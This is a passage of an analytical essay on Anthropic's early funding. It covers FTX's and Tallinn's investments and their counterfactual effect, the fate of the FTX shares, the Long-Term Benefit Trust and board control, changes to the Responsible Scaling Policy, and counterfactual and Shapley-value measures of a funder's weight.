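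But when the founders left OpenAI, they already knew people like Tallinn, who had offered to finance safety research there and met Amodei regularly at its offices. (Semafor says that he gave OpenAI nothing in the end, but OpenAI named him as a donor in 2018.) Even before anyone had promised money, the founders could reasonably expect rich people who shared their worries to hear them out. That expectation may have made it easier to resign. A list of payments would not show its effect, but it is the best reason to doubt that Anthropic would have started at the same time and with the same people without such backers.

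Tallinn's investment is a weaker reason to doubt that Anthropic would have started at all. Amodei's colleagues were leaving OpenAI because they disagreed with it, and they would still have disagreed without Tallinn. They could have found jobs at several other companies, so the main danger was that the group would split up.

The money probably affected Anthropic's pace more than whether it started. If Anthropic had raised $40 million from ordinary investors, as Cohere did that September, the money would have lasted about nine months at OpenAI's 2018 rate of spending, compared with 29 months for the $124 million it did raise. The founders would have had to train smaller models, hire fewer people or go back to investors before the end of their first year. Even with the larger sum, they announced another round after eleven months.

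## What did FTX's 500 million dollars change at Anthropic?

FTX's money probably let Anthropic grow faster and wait longer before raising more. Anthropic would probably have survived without it, because its $124 million Series A would have kept a small laboratory going well into 2022. A much smaller second round might have delayed the first Claude models by a few months, but that estimate depends on how much Anthropic spent in 2022, which is not public.

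### The round and its price

In April 2022 Anthropic announced a Series B of $580 million and said Bankman-Fried had led it. The other investors it named were Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, Nishad Singh, a senior engineer at FTX, and three investors from the Series A: McClave, Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. It named no venture capital firms. The announcement doesn't show whether conventional investors balked at the price or the founders preferred people who shared their worries.

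Bankman-Fried's $500 million was 86 per cent of the Series B and 71 per cent of the first two rounds combined. Coinspeaker attributes $530 million of the Series B to him and his former associates, which would mean that Ellison and Singh invested about $30 million. Their money also belongs in the narrow count and would raise those shares to 91 and 75 per cent. On the broad count, McClave is the only named Series B investor whose money was not effective-altruist capital.

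Alameda probably paid the $500 million in October 2021, six months before the April 2022 date most people give. Unchained and The Block both take the October date from a February 2024 motion in which the FTX estate, the administrators of the bankrupt group, asked a court for permission to sell the shares. Bankman-Fried's own lawyers put the purchase in April 2022, according to Blockworks' *SBF defense petitions court to let them bring up Anthropic investment*. The October date is more reliable because the estate had the bank records, and April 2022 is when the public heard about the round. In October 2021, only five months after the Series A, technology shares were near their peak. Replacement money would have been easier to find then than in the following spring, although Anthropic also had less to show for itself.

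Anthropic did not disclose its valuation in the round. A press estimate at the time put it at about $4 billion, and at that valuation $500 million would have bought 12.5 per cent of the company. crypto.news' *FTX sells remaining Anthropic shares for $452m* says the stake began at nearly 14 per cent, which implies a valuation of about $3.6 billion. But that percentage may describe the whole $580 million round, which would have bought 14.5 per cent of the company at a $4 billion valuation.

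The number of shares provides a rough check on the size of Alameda's stake. The estate sold about 44.5 million shares in 2024, so Alameda had paid about $11.20 a share if it had sold none earlier. Forge's figures for the Series A imply that Anthropic then had about 242 million shares. Adding the 52 million or so that Anthropic sold in the Series B puts Alameda's stake at 15 per cent. Anthropic presumably set aside more shares for new staff between the two rounds, which would bring the stake down towards 12.5 per cent.

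By January 2024, Alameda's stake in Anthropic had fallen to 7.84 per cent. The FTX estate had not sold any shares, but Anthropic had issued many more. If Alameda's 44.5 million shares were 7.84 per cent of the total, the company had about 568 million shares, up from 356 million at the $4 billion valuation. Reports that Alameda paid $500 million for 8 per cent combine the price it originally paid with the smaller percentage it held later.

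The share price matters as much as the total invested. Alameda paid more than four times the Series A price, which Forge gives as $2.57 a share, for a company that still had no product. At $2.57, Anthropic would have had to issue 195 million new shares to raise $500 million, and the buyer would have owned 45 per cent of the company. The founders would very likely have refused, so an investor who insisted on a price near $2.57 would probably have put in much less money.

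### No vote and no board seat

Alameda's shares carried no vote, and Bankman-Fried got no board seat. This is surprising, because an investor who supplies 86 per cent of a round can usually expect both.

In the announcement of the round, Dario Amodei talked about studying how AI systems change as they grow, and Daniela Amodei about the culture and governance Anthropic would need as it expanded. Neither mentioned Bankman-Fried in their quoted remarks. After FTX collapsed, Dario Amodei said Bankman-Fried had seemed a sensible investor because he was enthusiastic about AI and cared about safety. But he said he had also seen enough warning signs to sell Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and keep him off the board. Amodei had reason to stress his caution by then, but the terms were set before the collapse and support his account.

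The restrictions on FTX's shares also meant that the bankruptcy did not give anyone new a say in Anthropic. The buyers in the first sale accepted the same obligations and limitations that had bound the seller, under Clifton Bay Investments' *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024). Clifton Bay is the new name of Alameda Research Ventures, the Alameda subsidiary that held the shares.

### Whose money it was

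Peter Easton, an accounting professor, traced the payment for the prosecution at Bankman-Fried's trial. According to the Mendoza College of Business, he used documents including Alameda's bank statements and wire transfers. On 18 October 2023 he showed the jury a message in which Bankman-Fried suggested wiring $500 million to Anthropic from an Alameda Research Ventures account. He testified that $500 million of FTX customers' money had passed through a series of Alameda accounts that received customer deposits, then to an Alameda account that did not hold customer funds, and from there to Anthropic.

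The evidence that customer money paid for the Anthropic investment was clearer than for some of Alameda's other purchases. Easton described a transfer of customer funds equal to the whole Anthropic payment. Of the $300 million that went to K5 Global, a venture capital firm, he could say only that some must have come from customers, because up to $127 million could have come from elsewhere.

Kavuri, Abd-El-Razek and Rabitte (2024) argued in *Limited Objection*, a court filing by FTX customers, that the shares belonged to the customers and the estate had no right to sell them, because Bankman-Fried had admitted on the witness stand that customers' deposits paid for the stake. Bankman-Fried's lawyers had wanted to present the stake's gain to the jury as proof that Alameda invested well. Prosecutors replied that someone who invests stolen money is still guilty if the investment pays off. The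 judge sided with the prosecution, according to Blockworks' *Thai sex workers, Chinese bribes, and Signal messages*, so the jury never heard how much the stake had gained.

Calling this effective-altruist capital is only partly accurate. Bankman-Fried's views explain fairly well why he chose Anthropic, a small research company whose founders talked mostly about safety, but they don't explain where he found $500 million. In those months he was spending customers' money on many things, including a $551 million payment to a cryptocurrency miner, and few of them had much to do with doing good. An honest effective altruist with the same convictions might have led the round with a far smaller investment. The other investors who count as effective altruist under the broad definition, Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, put in at most $80 million between them, and only $50 million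 if Coinspeaker's figure is right.

FTX's customers, meanwhile, had supplied most of Anthropic's early money without knowing it.

### What the money paid for

Anthropic had about 40 staff when it announced the round and planned to hire more that year. It said the money would help build "large-scale experimental infrastructure" for studying the safety of AI models that need a great deal of computing power. Its work so far had included reverse-engineering small language models, to see how they produce their answers, and training larger ones to be "helpful and harmless". It had also found that some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, and argued from this that researchers have to study safety in large models, which was a reason to spend heavily on computing.

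Anthropic could not have used up the new money on staff alone. If each of its 40 people cost $400,000 a year, a generous assumption, the annual bill was $16 million, and the Series A would have covered it for more than seven years. Almost all the rest probably went on computing, either for experiments or for training the models that became Claude. Anthropic began selling access to Claude in early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Tallinn thought Anthropic could have started selling access much earlier, so a delay in training would not necessarily have delayed the launch by the same amount.

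### How long a smaller or later round would have held Anthropic back

It seems realistic that Anthropic could have raised a fifth as much in its Series B, $116 million, without FTX's money. The other investors supplied about $80 million of the actual round, so if they had stayed, a new investor would have needed to bring $36 million, or $66 million if Ellison and Singh had stayed out too. Cohere, Adept and Inflection, the other new AI companies of the time, raised $455 million between them in four rounds from September 2021 to May 2022, less than Alameda alone paid Anthropic. Finding a single investor to replace all $500 million would have been very hard, but raising a round of $100 million to $200 million would not have been.

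The table estimates how many months of work Anthropic would have lost by the end of February 2023, by which time the press had reported its first deal with Google. It rests on several assumptions:

- Anthropic spent its money at an even rate over the 21 months from June 2021.
- No other money would have arrived before March 2023.
- Google would still have invested, at the same time and on the same terms.
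- Progress depended on spending, so a month's spending that Anthropic could not afford cost it a month.

The middle column covers a different case, in which Anthropic raised the full $580 million but only in October 2022, a year late.

| Total spending by February 2023 | A fifth of the round | The full round, a year late | No Series B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | none | none | 4 months |
| $200 million | none | 3 months | 8 months |
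| $300 million | 4 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| $400 million | 8 months | 10 months | 14 months |

If Anthropic had raised only a fifth of the round, it would have had $240 million in total. The delay would then have been 21 × (1 − 240 ÷ total spending in millions of dollars) months, or zero if Anthropic spent less than $240 million.

The first two rows look more plausible. To spend $300 million in that time, Anthropic would have had to average more than $14 million a month, over three times OpenAI's monthly spending in 2018, when OpenAI had 113 staff. Anthropic had about a third as many people ten or eleven months into the period. But if it had spent only $200 million by February 2023, it would have had about $500 million in the bank, and it still took another $300 million from Google. It may have spent more than the first two rows assume, expected its spending to rise steeply, or wanted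 Google's computers as much as its cash.

A round a fifth the size would therefore probably have delayed Anthropic by zero to four months. This estimate is a little too low because it assumes an even spending rate. A company's costs usually rise as it grows, so Anthropic would have spent most of the money near the end, as it was running short. Managers also don't plan to spend their last dollar. With $240 million raised and $200 million already committed, they would have cut experiments or looked for new investors in the middle of 2022, when technology shares were falling and ChatGPT had not yet been released.

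That may have been the most valuable thing the $500 million bought. Anthropic could wait, and by the time it needed large sums again, investors were competing to provide them. (It could not have planned this, since hardly anyone expected ChatGPT to do what it did.)

The assumption about Google is the weakest. When Google invested, Anthropic had been working with Alameda's money for more than a year. Without it, Anthropic would have had less to show and might have got a smaller or later deal, which would have made the delay longer than the table shows.

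### The investor vanishes

FTX, Alameda and their affiliates began filing for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Anthropic lost its largest investor but kept the money. A bankrupt company's administrators can sometimes recover payments for which the company got too little in return, but Alameda had received shares that were probably worth at least what it had paid, and the estate chose to sell them.

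Other investors soon followed. Mollman (2023) reported in February 2023 that Google had invested about $300 million for roughly a tenth of the company. That implied a valuation of about $3 billion, less than the $4 billion estimated for the Series B. Other reports put the valuation at around $5 billion, at which $300 million would have bought only 6 per cent, so it is unclear whether the price had risen or fallen. In May 2023 Spark Capital, a venture capital firm, led a round of $450 million. Amazon promised up to $4 billion in September. Weeks later Google promised another $2 billion, paying $500 million of it up front, according to *Anthropic Cultivates Alternatives*. Within a year of the bankruptcy, other companies had promised Anthropic more than twelve times what Alameda had paid.

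By 2023 Anthropic could easily replace Bankman-Fried as an investor, but that doesn't show it could have done so in 2021. ChatGPT came out less than three weeks after the bankruptcy and changed what investors would pay for a language model company. By then Anthropic also had a team, published research and an early version of Claude, all built partly with his money. Its later fundraising also didn't test whether it could have replaced the $500 million, because it never had to pay that money back.

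The exact date of the Google deal would help show whether Google, or a company like it, might have invested in Anthropic earlier. ETCentric's *Google’s Investment in Anthropic Heats Up the AI Arms Race* (2023), citing the Financial Times, says that the two companies agreed the deal in late 2022, but doesn't give a month. If they settled the terms before ChatGPT came out on 30 November, then a large company was ready to pay hundreds of millions for a stake in Anthropic before the rush began, which would be fair evidence that earlier investment was possible. An agreement in December would be much weaker evidence. Even an agreement before ChatGPT would date from the autumn of 2022, not October 2021, when Anthropic was less than a year old.

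Google's money also came with conditions that Alameda's did not. Data Center Dynamics reports that Google got an exclusive contract to supply Anthropic with cloud computing. If Bankman-Fried had not invested, the founders might have had to accept similar conditions a year earlier. He asked for very little in return, and such terms would have been harder to replace than the money.

### What became of the shares

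The estate first tried to sell the stake in June 2023, but the attempt stalled. By early 2024 it wanted to sell quickly, both to profit from the enthusiasm for AI and because it feared that Anthropic would issue more shares and shrink its percentage further. The American Bankruptcy Institute reports that the judge approved the sale in February, after the customers who had objected agreed to it on condition that they could claim the proceeds later.

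The estate sold the shares in two batches, at about $30 each.

| Sale | Proceeds | Approximate number of shares | Largest buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | $884 million | 29.5 million | ATIC Third International Investment Company |
| About two months later | $452 million | 15 million | G Squared |

ATIC paid nearly $500 million for some of FTX's Anthropic shares. It has links to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi government investment fund, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. In the same sale, the trading firm Jane Street paid nearly $100 million and funds that Fidelity manages paid about $44 million. G Squared, a venture capital firm, paid about $135 million in the second sale.

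The $30 price was probably close to the most that buyers would pay, because until the court approved the March sale, the contract let the estate bring in new buyers who offered more and cut the allocation of those who had offered least.

The sales raised $1.34 billion, 2.7 times what Alameda had paid. Tallinn reasoned that a worried investor keeps out investors who don't care. If Bankman-Fried's purchase did any good this way, the sales undid it, because less than three years after he bought the shares, a large part of them belonged to a foreign government's fund, a trading firm and ordinary investment funds.

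The shares would be worth far more today. The total share count confirms the ten-for-one split that the founders' holdings suggested. It was about 1.64 billion at the May 2026 sale, based on the valuation Fortune (2026) reported, and about 16.9 billion at the November listing, based on figures in News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026).

The estate's 44.5 million shares would thus have become 445 million, worth $37 billion at the offer price of $83. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the stock closed at $97.17 on 19 November, its first day of trading. At that price the estate's shares would be worth about $43 billion, or 32 times what the estate received.

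The estate was right that its stake would shrink. The 7.84 per cent it held in January 2024 would now be about 2.6 per cent, but Anthropic's value grew much faster than the stake would have shrunk. The estate's job was to repay customers who had already waited more than a year, and few people would have advised it to risk their money on a single young company a second time.

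## Did the investors or the founders give Anthropic its form?

Anthropic's founders gave the company most of its form, and built the unusual parts after the effective-altruist rounds. They created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect some of the directors, and published their safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. By then FTX was bankrupt and ordinary investors were supplying the money. The early investors may have helped by leaving nobody in a position to object. Effective altruism influenced Anthropic more through people than through money. Several founders had spent years around the movement, and most of the first trustees came from it.

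### A company with a stated purpose

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, the kind of company Musk registered during the 2017 talks at OpenAI. Its directors must weigh its shareholders' returns, its stated purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, gives the purpose as responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

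The founders appear to have chosen to make Anthropic a public benefit corporation when they incorporated it in 2021, before they sold any shares. Investors give up little under this form. The directors decide how to balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit, and under Delaware law only shareholders, not customers or the general public, can sue them over it. In a listed company, those who sue must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

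### How the trust works

Anthropic created the trust's shares, called Class T, when it closed its Spark Capital-led Series C in May 2023, according to Anthropic. The shares carry no claim on profits, and the trustees use them only to elect and remove directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who advised the company, explains that the trust would at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three. Each step depended on time passing or on Anthropic reaching certain milestones, which included raising set amounts of money.

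The trust has no management role. In December 2023, a spokesperson told TheWrap, for *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee. But the board can, so trustees who choose most of the directors have an indirect way to do it.

In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors now made up a majority of the board. Kingston, who has followed the trust on a discussion forum, asked whether Anthropic had kept its promise of a majority by September 2027 and answered "Kinda." But Jay Kreps, another trust appointee, resigned in May, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reported that his seat was still empty on 7 October. That left three trust-appointed directors (Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder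 Reed Hastings and the former White House official Chris Liddell) and three others (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected). In a tie, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, normally has the deciding vote.

The listing in November changed the arrangement again. The founders now jointly hold a single Class F share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, so they can choose the directors whom the trust does not. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes a board on which the trust elects three directors, the shareholders elect three, and the trust nominates a seventh with the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders are likely to control that committee, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei will sit on it. To dismiss Dario Amodei, the trustees would therefore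 need the vote of either the seventh director, whom the founders had probably accepted, or a director the founders had elected.

Shareholders can also change the trust. Anthropic's lawyers wrote in 2023 that a large enough majority could do so without the trustees' agreement, and that the required majority would rise over time. loops found no such power in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Google's and Amazon's shares carry no votes, so they do not count towards the majority. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The trust can therefore protect Anthropic from outside investors much better than it can restrain the founders.

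### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. It sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on the levels that biologists use for dangerous germs, and matched each one with security measures and limits on use. Anthropic promised to pause if a model became dangerous enough for a higher level before that level's safeguards were ready. The board had to approve any changes after consulting the trust.

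Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy over time. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, by itbb, says that version 2.0, from October 2024, replaced some numerical limits with descriptions. Within a week, SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers on how they manage risk, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, moving it from "moderate" to "weak". It cut the score to 1.7 a year later. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards and would continue development if it had no significant lead over a competitor.

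itbb points out that Anthropic took each of these steps at a higher valuation, and that it raised $30 billion in the month of the last one. But Anthropic's valuation rose so steadily that nearly everything it did after 2023 happened at a higher valuation than whatever came before. Competition is at least as good an explanation. A company that pauses alone may only hand its customers to less careful rivals, and thezvi notes that in the prospectus Anthropic still declines to slow down unless the whole industry does.

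The dates matter for judging the investors' influence.

| Date | Change | Timing relative to the effective-altruist rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Public benefit corporation | Apparently before the Series A |
| May 2023 | Class T shares for the trust | Two years after the Series A and six months after FTX's bankruptcy |
| September 2023 | First trustees named, first scaling policy | After both rounds |
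| October 2024 | Scaling policy loosened | After FTX's estate had sold its shares |
| February 2026 | Pledge to pause dropped | Same |
| April 2026 | Trust-appointed directors become a majority | Same |
| November 2026 | Founders' Class F share | Same |

### Did the investors require it?

An investor can impose a structure by making it a condition of the money. FTX was in no position to do this because it had a non-voting stake and no board seat, and it went bankrupt before Anthropic created the trust.

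Tallinn had more opportunity to influence Anthropic's form, since he led the Series A and could have asked for almost any terms. He had wanted a board seat for Luke Muehlhauser, who did join the board and was still a director when Anthropic created the trust and published the scaling policy. Muehlhauser, an employee of the movement's largest funder, therefore had a say in both decisions, though not a controlling one. He left the board in May 2024. His presence is the best evidence that the investors helped shape Anthropic's form, but no evidence shows that he or Tallinn proposed the trust or the policy.

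The agreements in which investors might have set conditions are private. loops mentions an investors' rights agreement and a voting agreement that apparently binds the trust, and a clause in either could prove this reading wrong. But if the early investors had insisted on a trust in 2021, they would probably have wanted it in place before the company spent their money, not two years later.

The investors also didn't have enough votes to impose Anthropic's form. The Series A investors held about a fifth of the company before the Series B, and Alameda's shares didn't vote. The founders and staff held most of the rest. They could have changed the charter over the investors' objections, unless the investors had a veto as a group, which is common in venture deals.

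### Would other investors have allowed it?

More plausibly, the early investors did not obstruct the founders. If a conventional venture capital firm had led the Series A and obtained the usual veto over new classes of shares, the founders would have needed its consent in 2023 to let people with no stake in Anthropic choose most of the board. The firm might have refused, or demanded something in return.

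It is hard to say what such a firm would have accepted in 2021. The public benefit corporation is unlikely to have been an obstacle, since Inflection also took that form and raised more than Anthropic had. Khosla and Microsoft had already accepted much stranger terms in OpenAI's capped-profit company, but Khosla's apology to his investors suggests that few firms would have joined him.

It would have been harder to get investors to accept the trust, but the Series C investors did accept it. Spark, an ordinary venture capital firm, led the round at which Anthropic created the Class T shares. In return, investors got a director of their own. loops reports that under earlier versions of the charter, certain decisions listed in a private agreement needed the approval of either that director or 61 per cent of the board. So the professional investors bargained for a board seat and a partial veto,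 and let the trust go ahead.

Google and Amazon accepted even less control. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that they hold Class N shares, which normally carry no votes. A conventional investor in 2021 might not have done the same, because Google and Amazon first invested in 2023, when Anthropic had more to offer. They also sell it computing power, which gives them revenue and influence that a venture capital firm lacks. Competition regulators might well have objected if the two companies had taken votes or board seats.

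The non-voting terms of FTX's investment may have mattered more than FTX's willingness to wait for a return. When Anthropic set up the trust, Alameda's shares belonged to a bankruptcy estate whose duty was to get as much money as possible for creditors. If those shares had carried votes, the estate would have had good reason to oppose anything that might lower their price. Dario Amodei had insisted on the restriction because he distrusted Bankman-Fried, so the founders deserve credit too.

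Early money from sympathetic investors probably made the trust easier to create and spared the founders a negotiation over it. But Spark's acceptance of the trust suggests that the founders would have won that negotiation by 2023.

### What the founders wanted

The founders had quit good jobs at OpenAI over safety, so they were likely to think hard about who would control their next company. Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah were interested in safety before Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI anything. In 2016, while both worked at Google, they co-wrote a widely read paper on practical safety problems in AI.

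TheWrap reports that the founders knew the pitfalls of OpenAI's structure and wanted to avoid them. OpenAI's nonprofit board had no duty to investors. Anthropic's founders chose a conventional board with duties to shareholders and added a separate trust to choose most of its members. They did this six months before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had advised OpenAI and spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that stability was a key aim, but she thought Anthropic could still have a crisis like OpenAI's.

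Anthropic's lawyers trace the trust to the founders' commitment to social good, but they advise the company, so their account is weak evidence of motive. The founders may also have wanted to protect their own positions, since investors who can't elect most of the board can't easily replace them. The founders' conduct in 2026 fits either explanation. With buyers eager for the shares, they could have dropped the trust as an obstacle to the listing. They kept it and gave themselves a lasting majority of the votes on most other matters. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes the prospectus, which calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They have also pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, which suggests that money was not their motive. But Lichtenberg notes that the Class F share lets each of them keep a say in how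 it is voted even after giving away as much as 98 per cent.

The founders chose to set up the trust and the Class F share, whether to protect the mission or their own position. Profit-seeking investors had no reason to ask for either, and the early investors no longer had the bargaining power to demand them.

### How close the founders were to effective altruism

Dario Amodei was one of the first fifty or so people to sign the pledge many effective altruists take to give away a tenth of their income. Karnofsky, his former housemate and now his brother-in-law, joined Anthropic in early 2025. TheWrap described the company's leadership as close to the movement.

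Anthropic distances itself from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she was not an expert on it, didn't identify with the term and thought it somewhat outdated. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that this was not candid, given her marriage to Holden Karnofsky and her brother Dario's Giving What We Can pledge.

Both sides have a point. A person can sign a giving pledge in her twenties or marry a prominent effective altruist without taking the movement's label. Anthropic also had practical reasons to avoid the label after Bankman-Fried's fraud, and many of its staff never had anything to do with the movement. But whether the founders accept the label does not settle where their ideas came from. Dario Amodei spent years discussing the dangers of AI with people at the centre of the movement, sometimes at home. He also worked on AI for a living and could have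 formed the same worries without those people, as Tallinn and Musk did.

### The first trustees

The choice of trustees gives a clearer sign of the movement's influence. In September 2023, after what it called a year-long search, Anthropic named five people:

- **Neil "Buddy" Shah** ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative and had been a managing director of GiveWell.
- **Zachary Robinson** ran the American arm of Effective Ventures and later became chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism.
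- **Paul Christiano**, the former OpenAI researcher and Open Philanthropy adviser, had founded the Alignment Research Center.
- **Kanika Bahl** ran Evidence Action, a health charity that GiveWell had recommended.
- **Jason Matheny** ran the research organisation RAND and had founded the Georgetown centre where Toner worked, which Open Philanthropy funded.

TheWrap counted at least two trustees with ties to effective altruism. By a looser standard all five did, though running a charity that effective altruists fund does not make someone an effective altruist. Anthropic wanted trustees who understood AI risk or public benefit and had no financial interest in the company. In 2023 a large share of such people, especially those who understood AI risk, had worked with organisations that Open Philanthropy funded.

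The movement's money may therefore have shaped Anthropic indirectly, through grants to other organisations. For years Open Philanthropy had funded research groups and charities from which Anthropic could recruit. This network also influenced Anthropic's scaling policy, on which the evaluation team at Christiano's research organisation advised. Neither the narrow nor the broad count includes these grants, because none went to Anthropic.

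Few of those people remain. Christiano left for the American government's AI Safety Institute, and Matheny left because of a possible conflict of interest. Anthropic then announced the appointment of Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Robinson's parting statement appeared in Anthropic's announcement that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a specialist in law and international affairs, was joining. By late October 2026, Cuéllar and Bahl had also left. Lichtenberg lists Shah as chair, three other members (Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs) and one empty seat.

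Trustees elect their own successors, so those with ties to effective altruism helped replace themselves with people from outside the movement. thezvi complains that the trust now looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Someone who distrusts the movement might consider that an improvement, and Bernanke and Fontaine know more than most AI researchers about how governments handle a crisis.

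### The comparison with OpenAI

OpenAI is the best available test of whether an AI lab needs effective-altruist money to adopt an unusual structure. It became a nonprofit without any of that money, and other donors had supplied most of its funds by the time it adopted its Charter and created its capped-profit company. So founders who worry about AI will sometimes restrict their own company without effective-altruist funders telling them to.

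A single comparison is limited evidence, and these two cases are not independent. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI while it was adopting its Charter and its capped-profit company, so they may have copied its practice of inventing new structures. Open Philanthropy also had a seat on OpenAI's board when OpenAI made both changes. The comparison supports only the narrow claim that founders didn't need this money to try something unusual. It doesn't show that Anthropic would have chosen the same trust with other backers.

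Tallinn backed more than 100 start-ups, and few if any are known for anything like Anthropic's trust. That suggests his investment alone did not lead companies to adopt such a structure, though he had little reason to ask for one from a company that did not build AI. DeepMind is the most relevant exception. Its founders obtained a promise of an ethics board when Google bought the company in 2014. But Tallinn had been an investor and director there, so this example does not show whether the idea came from him or from founders who already shared his worries.

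### What has outlasted the early investors

The Series A shares have shrunk to less than 3 per cent of Anthropic, and others now own FTX's former stake. Anthropic is still a public benefit corporation with the same stated purpose. The trust also remains, and it can elect more directors than it could in 2023. Non-voting shares for large partners still exist as Class N. Anthropic has put 846.8 million of them, about 5 per cent of the company, into a fund for public benefit, where they will remain non-voting.

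The pledge to pause is gone, as are Muehlhauser's seat and most of the first trustees. The trust has not yet faced its hardest test, because the founders can still outvote the other shareholders. Lichtenberg reports that the Class F share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. KSL adds that the directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, so outsiders could not replace the whole board at once. The trustees would have more power over Anthropic than anyone else, and by then they might all be people no early investor had met.

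## How can a funder's counterfactual weight be measured?

A funder's counterfactual weight can be measured in at least four ways, and the same payment can look large on one measure and negligible on another. Good Ventures gave over a fifth of the donations OpenAI received up to 2020, yet OpenAI would probably have survived without that money. People who consider only one of these facts tend to misunderstand each other.

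### Share of funds

The easiest measure is the funder's share of all the money the laboratory received. It requires no guesswork about what would have happened otherwise, but it depends heavily on the cutoff date. Good Ventures' share of OpenAI's funding falls to almost nothing once Microsoft's first investment is included. FTX supplied most of Anthropic's Series B, but its $500 million is only about 0.4 per cent of all the money Anthropic has raised.

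A funder can also keep its share low on purpose. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 that it was often hesitant to provide too much of any one organisation's funding. A funder that limits its share in this way will usually pick recipients that could survive without its money.

### The simple counterfactual

A funder's counterfactual weight normally means the simple counterfactual, which is the outcome with the funder minus the outcome without it. The outcome can be any result of interest, such as whether a laboratory exists or how much money it raises.

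People often go wrong when they imagine the world without a funder. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns against removing one party without considering how the others would have acted in its absence. If we take $30 million out of OpenAI's accounts and change nothing else, OpenAI runs out of cash in October 2018. But Reid Hoffman gave more when Musk stopped paying, so he might have done the same if Good Ventures had given nothing.

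The OpenAI grant therefore has a counterfactual weight close to zero when measured by whether the laboratory would have existed without it. So does FTX's investment, because Anthropic already had $124 million. FTX's weight is very high when measured by the amount raised. If Anthropic could have raised only a fifth of its Series B without FTX, FTX's simple counterfactual contribution is 80 per cent of the round.

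Adding up different people's simple counterfactual impacts doesn't give their combined impact. The post imagines a donor, Victoria, who hears about effective altruism from one organisation and gives $1 million to charities that another recommends. If any one of the three had been missing, the charities would not have got the money, so each has a counterfactual impact of $1 million. Their combined impact is only $1 million, so the post concludes that the three figures should not be added together. Joey (2018), in *Triple counting impact in EA*, worried about the same sort of error and compared it to the World Health Organization in the 1990s, where groups using different methods sometimes counted one death two or three times.

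The sum of simple counterfactuals can also be too small. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time. Each has a simple counterfactual of zero because the other would still have invented it, although their combined contribution was plainly more than zero.

### Delay

One simple measure is delay, or how much later a laboratory would have reached the same point without the money. It is useful for a laboratory that would have existed anyway, because the money could still have made it grow sooner. The OpenAI grant paid for at most seven months of work at the 2018 rate of spending, and a much smaller Series B would probably have delayed Anthropic by zero to four months.

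Measuring a funder's weight as a delay in months requires choosing a milestone, and some milestones matter more than others. A three-month delay in 2018 might have meant a later research paper, while the same delay in 2022 might have meant Anthropic had no model ready when ChatGPT set off the rush to invest. An early delay may also shrink, because a laboratory can catch up by copying what others publish. If the founders give up and take other jobs, the laboratory never reaches the milestone, so there is no delay to measure.

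### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out his value in the early 1950s as a way of dividing what a group achieves among its members. Imagine that the contributors join one at a time. Each gets credit for whatever their arrival adds to what the people already there could achieve. A contributor's Shapley value is the average of that credit over every possible order of arrival:

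φᵢ = Σ [ s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *i* is the contributor, *n* is the number of contributors, and *v(S)* is what a group *S* could achieve alone. The sum covers every group *S* that does not include *i*, and *s* is the size of *S*. The fraction in the first bracket is the proportion of possible arrival orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

Sempere proposed that charitable funders use Shapley values in place of simple counterfactuals. The contributors' Shapley values always add up to the total value they produce together, and contributors who play the same part get the same credit, so Newton and Leibniz each get half the credit for inventing calculus. Nobody can claim more credit by waiting until others have paid.

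He also argued that funders would make better choices with the Shapley value. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. One project costs $2,000 and does 15 units of good. Two others cost $1,000 each and do 10 units each. If both donors fund the expensive project, each has a simple counterfactual of 15, because the project fails if either withdraws. Each would have a counterfactual of only 10 from a cheap project, so donors who want the largest simple counterfactual will pick the expensive one and produce 15 units in total. Their Shapley values for the expensive project are 7.5 each, compared with 10 for a cheap one, so donors who want the largest Shapley value will pick the cheap projects and produce 20 units.

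### A laboratory with two willing funders

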